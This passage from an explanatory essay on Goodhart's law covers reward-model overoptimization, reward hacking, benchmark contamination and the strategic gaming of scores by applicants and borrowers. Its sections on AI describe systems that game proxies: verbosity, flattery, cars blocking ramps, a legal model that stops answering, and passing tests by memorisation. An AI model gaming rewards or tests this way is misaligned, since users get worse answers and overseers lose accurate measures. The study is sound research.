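In most of these experiments, the metric comes from a reward model, a program that predicts how much people would like an answer. Developers fit it to examples in which people picked the better of two answers, then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

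The target (G) is how good an answer really is, and the metric (M) is the reward model's score. Gaming (H) is whatever training adds to the score without improving the answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives long-windedness and flattery as typical forms. The population is now the many possible answers of one system, instead of many applicants with one score each. R is the correlation across the answers the system currently produces, and training changes which answers those are.

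### The gold-model experiment

Asking people to rate answers at every stage would be expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies.

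Gao and colleagues then raised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the system writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. This selects among answers without changing the system. Reinforcement learning changes the system, making high-scoring answers more likely.

They measured pressure by how far the answers had moved from those of the starting system. The measure is the KL divergence, the average over the new answers of

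log(probability now ÷ probability at the start)

A post by OpenAI on best-of-n sampling gives a simple case. If a system keeps only a particular 1 per cent of the answers it used to write, its divergence from its original output is log 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Picking the best of n answers gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 10 nats when n is 60,000.

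With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted separately to each method, the gold score's gain over the starting system was

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

Both curves rise, peak and fall, even though the proxy score kept climbing. The first peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

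Larger reward models had a smaller b, so training could go further before the gold score fell. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered little. A model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

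Distance is a poor way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked similar. In their set-up, lowering the reward as distance increased had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier.

They worked out, but did not test, what might happen if developers replaced the proxy with a newly trained one k times during training. If every stage followed the same curve, the extra gain would total b × d × log k.

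### Why the peak is where R reaches zero

These curves show the average quality of answers, whereas much of the model is about R. A short derivation connects them. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each answer to a prompt by e^(λM), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This is the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, though real training only approximates it. Raising λ by a small amount δ multiplies each probability by a further 1 + δM, so the new average of G is

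(average of G + δ × average of G × M) ÷ (1 + δ × average of M)

For small δ, the new average quality is the old average plus δ times the covariance of G and M. Average quality therefore rises while R among the current answers is positive, peaks when R reaches zero and falls once R is negative. In this idealised case, once a system is past its peak, its higher-scoring answers tend to be worse.

If G and the reward model's error were both normal and independent, the covariance would never change. The gain in quality, measured in the target's initial standard deviations, would be √2 × R × d, a straight line in d. Such noise lowers the slope but can't bend the line downwards. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the bend mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the reward model's training examples, so it keeps rewarding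 length after extra length has stopped helping.

### What later experiments changed

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the stand-in for quality. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

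Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, answer quality is normally distributed and a dataset has C comparisons, which cover at most 2C answers. The best of N normal draws is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average, so the possible gain grows only with the square root of log C, however strong the optimisation. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log C), going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise it by 41 per cent.

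Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the rule explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gain. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the data show that returns diminish steeply but do little to settle the exact formula. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool rather than training a system against the proxy.

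A more troubling result for developers choosing a reward model comes from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), which trained language models to judge which of two stories was better. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first and others answered at once. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size. But when used to train story-writing systems, the judges that answered at once produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons.

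In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. A writer trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge had a rating of 542 at that step. Accuracy on fixed stories measures R before any optimisation pressure, and here it did not predict well how R would hold up. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods. A smaller check with another gold judge was inconclusive.

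### How good is the gold model?

The gold model is itself a proxy. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs on Reddit votes, and it agreed with the votes 79 per cent of the time on stories it hadn't seen. Nobody measured how often it agreed with people about the stories that the trained systems wrote, although that was the agreement that mattered.

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiment is that it measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. They mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on the same people's judgements would have given this behaviour a high score.

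The experiments can miss errors that the gold model and the proxy share. If the gold model scores long answers too highly, a proxy trained on its labels will probably do the same. Training then lengthens the answers and both scores rise, even though readers would notice no improvement. Actual quality may therefore peak earlier than the experiments suggest. Gao and colleagues also thought their systems were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable systems.

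### A geometric explanation

Small artificial worlds avoid the problem because the researcher writes down the true reward. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the possible points form a region with flat sides. Any reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so the true reward and the proxy each increase in one fixed direction. The angle between these directions measures how much the two rewards differ.

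A system optimising the proxy first moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the system reaches a side of the region, it has to move along that side, which may lead away from the true reward.

In a small example, the true reward is x + y. Each unit of x uses 3 units of a resource, each unit of y uses 1, and 10 units are available. The system starts with x and y both at 1.

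- If the proxy is x alone, x rises to 3 and the true reward climbs from 2 to 4. The resource has then run out, and each further unit of x means giving up 3 units of y. The system ends at x = 3.33 and y = 0, with a true reward of 3.33.
- If the proxy is 2x + y, the system reaches the limit at about x = 2.7 and y = 1.9, where the true reward is 4.6. From there the proxy gains most by trading x for y, so the true reward goes on rising to 10, the best possible.

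The first case resembles the school that gave up untested skills once its resources ran out. The second shows that a moderately better proxy can lead to a completely different end point. Karwowski and colleagues add that each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, which makes a fall in the true reward more likely as optimisation pressure grows.

In their experiments on grids, trees and randomly generated worlds, the true reward rose and then fell 19.3 per cent of the time. They made the proxies by blending the true reward with another random reward, so the figure applies to proxies made that way and can't be carried over to commercial AI systems.

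They also derive a rule for stopping in time. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, and the system is moving at an angle φ to the proxy. In the worst case, the system is moving at an angle of φ + θ to the true reward. The true reward can fall only if this sum exceeds 90 degrees, so the designer should stop at that point.

The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. In the example, the rule stops the system at the peak of 4 when the proxy is x. When the proxy is 2x + y, it stops the system at 4.6 and misses the climb to 10, because some other true reward within the same angle would have fallen. The guarantee also depends on knowing θ, and a designer who underestimates it may get no protection.

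### Can a penalty on distance prevent the fall?

Developers commonly reduce the reward in proportion to the system's KL divergence from the model it was trained from, to keep its behaviour close to what the reward model can judge. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this safeguard can fail if the reward model's error has a heavy tail.

Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x of at least 1. An error above a million then occurs once in a billion billion answers. A system that gives an answer with an error that large once in 100,000 times raises its average reward by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the original system is only about 0.0003 nats, because almost all its answers are the same as before, and no better. If the error were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average by 10 would take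 at least 50 nats.

The penalty works if error and quality are independent and both have light tails. Relaxing it then raises quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. The heavy-tailed result proves only that there are ways to earn a huge reward that incur little penalty and don't improve quality, and training might not find them.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Most of their tests suggested light tails, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring string in 1 per cent of answers would have taken about 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. But the guarantee also requires error and quality to be independent, and they doubt that this holds in practice. They conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training against imperfect reward models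 has worked as well as it has.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses correlation to define reward hacking, the usual name in AI for gaming a reward. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate positively with the true reward under some reference behaviour, such as that of ordinary drivers. Hacking occurs if a system optimised for the proxy then gets less true reward than the reference behaviour does.

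In one traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is shorter total commuting time. Among human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved quickly while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference behaviour, and let R be their correlation there. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, proxy − R × true reward, has a variance of 1 − R². A change in behaviour can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence (χ²), another measure of distance. So

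gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − R²) × χ²)) ÷ R

If R is 0.9 and χ² is 4, unexplained variation could account for up to 0.87 of a 1.5 rise in the proxy, so the true reward must have risen by at least 0.70.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise χ², measured over the situations a system gets into. The usual KL penalty compares only the actions taken in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly smaller insulin doses each time barely raised the KL penalty but eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better). The last column shows the better result from two versions of the new penalty.

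| Setting | Reference behaviour | Proxy, no penalty | Usual KL penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below the reference level in all five settings. The last two columns somewhat overstate how well both penalties would work in practice, because they show results for whichever strength worked best, and a developer who can't see the true reward wouldn't know which that was. For the chatbot, the "true" reward was again a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the comparison with training directly on that larger model because they found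 that it could also be hacked under enough optimisation pressure.

Their definition of reward hacking excludes some falls from a peak. By this definition, a system that loses half its gain but stays above the reference level has not hacked its reward, although Karwowski and colleagues would count the loss. The two measures differ in the same way as Neth's actual and ideal proxy loss.

### Tracking the correlation during training

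All these results concern average reward, or correlation before and after training. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tracked R throughout training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding it for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correct answers. The proxy score rose steadily, while the share of questions answered correctly fell from 50 to 7 per cent.

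The correlation between proxy and true reward, calculated over a moving window, stayed near zero and finished at −0.02. This isn't the collapse that the model describes, because R was already low at the start. The system was close to guessing even before training, so hardly anything could have predicted which of its answers were right. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an exploit can be present from the beginning.

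The measure of true reward also missed some of the damage. It scored a right answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and no answer as 0. Before training, the system got 50 per cent right and 40 per cent wrong, an average of 0.10. Afterwards it got 7.2 per cent right and 3.7 per cent wrong, an average of 0.035. It had almost stopped answering. Its replies had grown until they hit a limit of 256 tokens (chunks of text), and the answer was supposed to come last. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the system had learned to avoid committing to an answer or ran out of room to give one. They ran the experiment once, on one model.

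The study shows that a reward can rise while the system becomes useless, but it has no measured curve of R falling from a high start. The gold-model experiments provide better, though indirect, evidence of such a fall.

### Leaked problems and faulty tests

A benchmark can lose its value without gaming. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that AI developers used to compare their systems. A system passes a problem if its changes to the code pass hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months.

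Faulty tests were one reason. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions. In the proxy-divergence model, these flaws count as noise because nobody chose them to raise a score. They aren't independent of the target, though, because they mostly penalise good work. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16 per cent of the whole set. If none of them were solvable from the description alone, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent, so the leading systems had little room left to differ.

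The other reason was that problems had leaked into training data, because they come from public code that developers train on. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, occasionally word for word. Leaks raise a score without improving skill, and they distort comparisons if one system was trained on more of the answers than another. But OpenAI presents no evidence that any developer leaked problems into training on purpose. By contrast, the systems described earlier that looked up past fixes in a project's history were gaming, because training had rewarded them for it.

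The two faults also interact. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the software's later release notes, so passing a problem like this is better evidence of memorisation than of skill.

OpenAI concludes that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software work. The audit makes this plausible for small differences near the top, but it included no separate measure of the systems' real work to compare with the scores, so it can't show how far R had fallen. The 59.4 per cent figure also doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the engineers reviewed only problems that a strong model had trouble with, where faulty tests were most likely to turn up.

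## How can divergence be detected and limited?

The correlation between test scores and knowledge can fall because applicants are gaming the test, but it also falls if the college looks only at high scorers, if applicants become more alike in knowledge, or if different people start to apply. The right response depends on the cause, which the college can't identify from the correlation alone.

### Four causes of the same correlation

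In the test from the earlier examples, knowledge has a standard deviation of 10 points, noise has a standard deviation of 5, and R is 0.89. Each of the four changes in the table lowers R to about 0.60. The last column gives the spread of scores around the best-fitting straight line for predicting score from knowledge.

| What happened | Spread of knowledge | Spread of scores | Scatter around the line |
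|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (R is 0.89) | 10 | 11.2 | 5 |
| Applicants game unequally, with a standard deviation of 12.4 | 10 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| The college looks only at the top 5% of scorers | 5.6 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Applicants become more alike in knowledge | 3.8 | 6.3 | 5 |
| Half the applicants now take the test in a second language, which costs them 25 points | 10 | 16.8 | 13.5 |

If applicants have become more alike, the scatter is still 5 points. The test is as accurate as before, but the differences between applicants are smaller, so rewriting the test to block tricks would not help. If the college has looked only at top scorers, the spreads of scores and knowledge both shrink, and R among all applicants is still 0.89. Gaming widens the spread of scores while the spread of knowledge stays the same.

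The second-language row looks almost identical to the gaming row. To tell them apart, the college has to calculate R separately for each language group. Within each group R is still 0.89, whereas gaming would have lowered it even among the kinds of people who applied before. The averages also help, because gaming raises scores relative to knowledge and the language problem lowers them.

Some gaming makes the metric rise less steeply with the target, without necessarily increasing the scatter. This happens when a tool lets good and bad workers produce similar proposals, as AI seems to have done on Freelancer.com.

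### Why audit a random sample?

The college already has the scores. To measure everything else in the table, it needs an audit measure, such as an hour-long oral examination that has no bearing on admission.

The college should audit a random sample of all applicants, including those it will reject, because range restriction would distort an audit of admitted students alone. If a college went from admitting half of its applicants to admitting a tenth, R among admitted students would fall from 0.77 to 0.64 without any gaming. Auditing suspiciously high scorers is a sensible way to catch cheats, but it gives a poor estimate of R.

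A random sample can be fairly small if the damage is large. The usual method relies on a transformation due to the statistician Ronald Fisher:

z = ½ × ln((1 + R) ÷ (1 − R))

If knowledge and scores are jointly normal, the standard error of z in a sample of n applicants is about 1 ÷ √(n − 3), whatever R is. The difference between two independent samples of that size has a standard error of √(2 ÷ (n − 3)). A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change if the true difference in z is 2.80 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). The college therefore needs

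n = 3 + 2 × (2.80 ÷ difference in z)²

In the earlier example of accelerating gaming, R falls from 0.894 to 0.597 as pressure rises from 0 to 4. z falls from 1.44 to 0.69, and the formula gives about 31 audits at each of the two dates. The same audits would probably also reveal average inflation of about 7 points, which R can't show.

Smaller falls take many more audits to detect. A fall from 0.89 to 0.80 requires 135 at each date, and a fall from 0.89 to 0.85 requires 450. Because a little gaming barely changes R, a college that relies on small audits will usually notice the problem late.

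These figures assume that the audit measures knowledge perfectly. If it correlates only 0.8 with knowledge, the college would see R fall from 0.72 to 0.48 and would need about 113 audits at each date instead of 31. Applicants may also make little effort in an examination that doesn't count. And if memorised templates also impress the oral examiner, the audit will have the same fault as the test and so won't detect it.

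A random sample also provides little information about the extremes. A sample of 31 applicants will usually include only one or two from the top 5 per cent of scorers, and will almost certainly miss a heavy-tailed error that affects one applicant in a thousand. A college that admits only the highest scorers should audit extra cases among them, then give those cases less weight when it estimates R for everyone.

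### Committing to a smaller weight

Suppose the audit does point to gaming. The college could abandon the test, but a gamed score may still contain useful information. Frankel and Kartik work out how much weight to give it. With no noise and r at zero, the loss in units of the target's variance is, as before,

(1 − β)² + k²β⁴

As β rises, the first term falls and the second, which comes from gaming, grows. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the loss is lowest when

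2k²β³ = 1 − β

At the fixed point, k²β³ = 1 − β. The extra factor of 2 arises because refitting treats the gaming in the data as given, although a lower weight would also reduce it. The best weight is therefore always below the fixed point. Ignoring the scores gives a loss of 1 in every row of this table.

| Manipulability (k) | Loss at the naive weight of 1 | Fixed-point weight | Loss | Best weight | Loss |
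|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Frankel and Kartik explain why the college should always set the weight at least slightly below the fixed point. The fixed-point weight is the best one for the current data, so the misallocation from lowering it slightly grows with the square of the change, while the reduction in information loss from less gaming grows in proportion to the change. With k = 1, lowering the weight by 0.01 reduces the information loss by 0.0064 and adds only 0.0004 of misallocation. Lowering it by 0.1 reduces the information loss by 0.064, ten times as much, but adds 0.036 of misallocation, about ninety times as much. The best reduction is somewhere around 0.1.

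When r is zero, moving from the fixed point to the best weight reduces the loss by less than a tenth. The college would get most of the benefit from abandoning the naive weight, which it could do by refitting. However, a lower weight reduces the burden of gaming on applicants, which is proportional to β² in the model and so is a quarter lower at 0.59 than at 0.68.

Commitment can matter far more when less knowledgeable applicants game more. In Frankel and Kartik's extreme case, where r is close to −1 and k is just above a quarter, gaming pulls everyone's scores together. At a weight of about 2, the scores are half as spread out as knowledge but in the right order, so doubling them gives almost perfect ratings. At the fixed point, a weight of nearly 4, gaming removes almost all the differences between scores, which makes them nearly worthless. The best weight here is double the naive one,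 so the advice to "use the data less" means using a lower weight than at the fixed point.

### Why is the commitment hard to keep?

When the college uses a weight of 0.59, applicants game less and the scores become more informative. An analyst who fits a line to those scores will get a weight of 0.74. That weight is right for this year's applicants, who have already finished gaming, and using it would reduce this year's loss from 0.29 to 0.26. But if future applicants expect the college to adopt the analyst's weight, they will game accordingly, and the college will drift back to the fixed point. To prevent this, the college has to keep the weight at 0.59 every year, even though refitting would reduce that year's loss.

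Competition makes this harder. Suppose a hundred similar colleges use the test, all at the fixed point. If one of them cuts its weight to 0.59, applicants will still prepare just as hard for the other ninety-nine, so its loss rises from 0.32 to 0.33. If all of them make the same cut, each college's loss falls to 0.29, but any one of them could then reduce its loss further by returning to a higher weight. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government could impose the lower weight, or that colleges could collude. They infer that a more competitive college sector may admit students less accurately.

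The advice to use less weight also reverses in some cases. If m (how easy the test is to game) is 1 and gaming ability itself makes up more than 38 per cent of what the college values, the college should set the weight above the fixed point. It may also prefer a higher weight if preparing for the test teaches applicants something. Frankel and Kartik add that a curved rule would typically do better than any straight-line rule, though a straight-line rule is easier for others to verify and for the college to stick to.

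To choose a weight at all, the college needs an estimate of k. If pressure hasn't changed the spread of knowledge and r is zero, the audits can supply one, because

1 ÷ R² = 1 + variance of noise + k²β²

with the variance of noise in units of the target's variance. An R of 0.894 when nothing depended on the test gives a noise variance of 0.25. An R of 0.60 at a weight of 1 then gives a k of 1.24. Allowing for the noise, the best weight is 0.50 and the fixed point is 0.57. But with only 31 audits, the 95 per cent interval for an R of 0.60 runs from 0.31 to 0.79. Even if the noise is known exactly, k could be anything from 0.6 to 3.0 and the best weight anything from 0.64 to 0.32. A sample large enough to show that R has fallen may be far too small to show how far to cut the weight.

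Putting less weight on the proxy reduces the optimisation pressure, as early stopping does in AI training. Other remedies keep the total reward the same but change what applicants can gain by gaming.

### Spreading the weight over several metrics

Suppose the college also has applicants' marks from early school years. Applicants can't change them now, so assume that nobody games them, but their noise is as spread out as knowledge itself. The test has no noise and a k of 1. With a weight of β₁ on the test and β₂ on the marks, the loss is

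(1 − β₁ − β₂)² + β₁⁴ + β₂²

| Arrangement | Weight on test | Weight on marks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The college sees both and keeps refitting | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.205 |
| An exam board combines them, and the college sees only the total | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.193 |
| The college commits to the best weights | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.188 |

Even without commitment, the marks reduce the loss from 0.32 to 0.205. The middle row shows a further gain from a mechanism that Ball (2025) analyses in *Scoring Strategic Agents*. An intermediary combines several measures into a score, and a decision-maker then makes the best use of it. The most accurate score underweights some measures to discourage gaming and overweights others so that the score is still right on average.

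The exam board can't just shrink both weights, because the college would notice that a 10-point lead in the total meant more than 10 points of knowledge and would scale the total back up. With a single test, shrinking the weight would therefore achieve nothing. But when the college sees only the total of two measures, it can't undo the mixture, so the score partly substitutes for a commitment. This is why Ball's decision-maker prefers the score to seeing all the underlying data.

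Frankel and Kartik draw a similar lesson for credit scores. If borrowers find it harder to manipulate the length of their credit history than the share of their credit limit they use, lenders should give the history relatively more weight than the data would justify after the fact.

This remedy relies more heavily on a noisier measure, so in the middle row an applicant with unlucky early marks suffers more than the data alone would justify. It fails if one trick works on every measure. For example, a second test adds nothing if the same essay templates can beat it. The remedy can also become less effective over time, because parents of younger children have a reason to game early marks once those marks count. Choosing the weights well cannot remove the problem entirely either. In an online appendix, Ball proves that no equilibrium reveals everyone's quality perfectly if people vary in their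 ability to distort each measure and that ability can't be worked out exactly from their ability to distort the others.

### Randomising decisions

A lottery among applicants who reach a pass mark lowers the expected reward for reaching it. Suppose half of a college's applicants are qualified and get the test's top score without gaming. Half of the unqualified applicants could also get the top score by gaming, but they would have to give up something worth 60 per cent as much to them as a place. If the college admits everyone with the top score, these applicants will game the test, and a quarter of its decisions will be wrong. If it admits each top scorer with a probability of 59 per cent, gaming is no longer worthwhile. Its only mistakes are then rejecting the qualified applicants who lose the lottery, who make up 20.5 per cent of all applicants.

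Braverman and Garg show more generally, in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), that randomised rules can be more accurate and save qualified people the cost of gaming, but they turn away some people who deserve to get in. In the example, the lottery makes things worse if the cost of gaming is less than half the value of a place, because the chance of admission has to be so low that the lottery keeps out more qualified applicants than gamers.

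Braverman and Garg also find that randomising makes the system unstable. Once the lottery has deterred gaming, every top scorer is qualified, and the college would do better to admit them all. Competition between colleges also weakens the deterrent. If two colleges each run a 59 per cent lottery, a top scorer has an 83 per cent chance of getting into at least one, so gaming becomes worthwhile again.

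Institutions are hard to hold to a lottery, so Braverman and Garg suggest making the measurements noisier, which a college can't reverse. They show that this sometimes improves both accuracy and fairness when changing their results is harder for some groups than for others. This result fits Si and Zhou's finding that a very precise test can attract unqualified applicants. But if a scholarship pays the same amount for every point, extra noise only makes the ratings worse.

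### Building the response into the rule

To use any of these remedies well, the college has to know how easily people can change what it measures. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this in a field experiment and used the results in their decision rule. Their model is similar to Frankel and Kartik's but covers many behaviours at once and allows some to be harder to manipulate than others.

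In Nairobi, 1,557 people installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. It imitated the apps that Kenyan lenders use to turn phone data into credit scores. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid people according to the app's predictions about them.

In the first stage, participants got a flat payment in some weeks. In other weeks, they got a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The number of texts sent responded to payment 49 times as strongly as the number of people called during working hours, although the estimate for texts is imprecise. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. Behaviours that were easier to change on average varied more between people when the researchers paid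 for them.

In the second stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers randomly assigned them a standard rule, which assumed that nobody would change their behaviour in response, or a robust rule, which used the measured costs of doing so. Some participants also saw the formula and an earnings calculator. The table gives the typical error in dollars (the root mean squared gap between what the rule paid people and what their real characteristics should have earned them), averaged over all characteristics.

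| Conditions | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Reward, formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Reward, formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

The robust rule did slightly worse than the standard rule when nobody had a reason to game, but 11 per cent better when participants knew the formula (p = 0.021). Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 per cent, whereas replacing a secret standard rule with a disclosed robust one raised the error by only 9.3 per cent.

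The standard income rule paid 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust rule paid almost the same for calls but reduced the deduction for texts sent to 0.11 cents. It also dropped the payment for texts received and deducted 0.12 cents for each evening text, a behaviour that was harder to change.

Björkegren and colleagues found that the simpler approach of excluding everything people can easily change discards useful information, because some of the best predictors, such as a phone's average battery level, were also easy to manipulate. They also simulated repeated retraining, which came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

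The experiment has limits as evidence for lenders or colleges. Phone data explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income, so if nobody had gamed the rules, paying everyone the same amount would have increased the error by only about 1 per cent. For the income rule alone, the robust version's advantage could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). The model also overestimated the disclosed standard rule's error, predicting $7.78 when it was actually $4.64. Participants had a week to respond to each rule, while borrowers can study a lender for months.

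Measuring the costs takes many weeks of paid experiments. As a cheaper alternative, Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to each payment. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, in simulations in the online appendix, using the guesses reduced the income rule's predicted error from $3.88 to $3.64, close to the $3.59 from using measured costs. The guesses didn't help for intelligence.

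A rule designed to offset gaming can fail badly if its designers misjudge how people will behave. Suppose a college wants applicants whose knowledge merits at least 70 points, and believes that anyone near the pass mark will add up to 14 points by gaming. It sets the mark at 84, and so rejects an applicant who merits 80 and doesn't game. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that rules designed for perfectly rational, perfectly informed people are brittle in this way. If any fraction of people is not perfectly strategic, the desirable stable rules that the theory predicts no longer exist. The Kenyan rules were less exposed to this problem, since they had no pass mark and allowed for differences in how people respond. But they relied on estimates of how hard it is to game each behaviour, which an app that sent texts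 automatically would make out of date.

### Keeping the criteria secret

Keeping the formula secret doesn't change its weights, but makes it harder for people to respond to them. In the Kenyan experiment, participants who didn't know the formula often guessed wrong. Only 38.5 per cent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction that the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4 per cent when participants could see it.

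A milder form of secrecy is to reveal which measures might count but not which ones will. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) study how randomised reward schemes can reduce gaming and improve effort in jobs with several tasks. Suppose a college sets two tests and tosses a coin afterwards to decide which one counts. Each point on either test is then worth half as much to applicants who don't mind risk, so they game each test half as much as they would if it were certain to count.

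But announcing that the two tests count equally would have exactly the same effect on gaming as secrecy would, and would also average out some of the noise. In this simple case, secrecy is better only if applicants dislike risk, in which case they game less but have to bear the uncertainty. Secrecy could also help if applicants would otherwise neglect whichever test they find harder to game.

Even when secrecy prevents gaming, the college loses the benefits of honest effort, because applicants who don't know which skills the college rewards can't respond by learning them. The law may also limit secrecy. The European Union's data protection law, for example, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them.

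The protection can also end abruptly. Björkegren and colleagues repeat a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months testing a lender's app with 30 SIM cards. Once he had worked out the criteria, he took $30,000 in a day and disappeared, so an audit the week before would have found little wrong.

Language models may make such detective work unnecessary. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) simulated people who divided their effort according to advice from GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, neither of which had the exact scoring formula. In most settings, their scores rose as much as those of simulated people who followed the standard theoretical model. The advice sometimes took more effort than the higher score was worth, and the study included no real applicants. Still, if applicants can use a chatbot to find out roughly what a college rewards, keeping the formula secret will mainly disadvantage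 those who don't use one.
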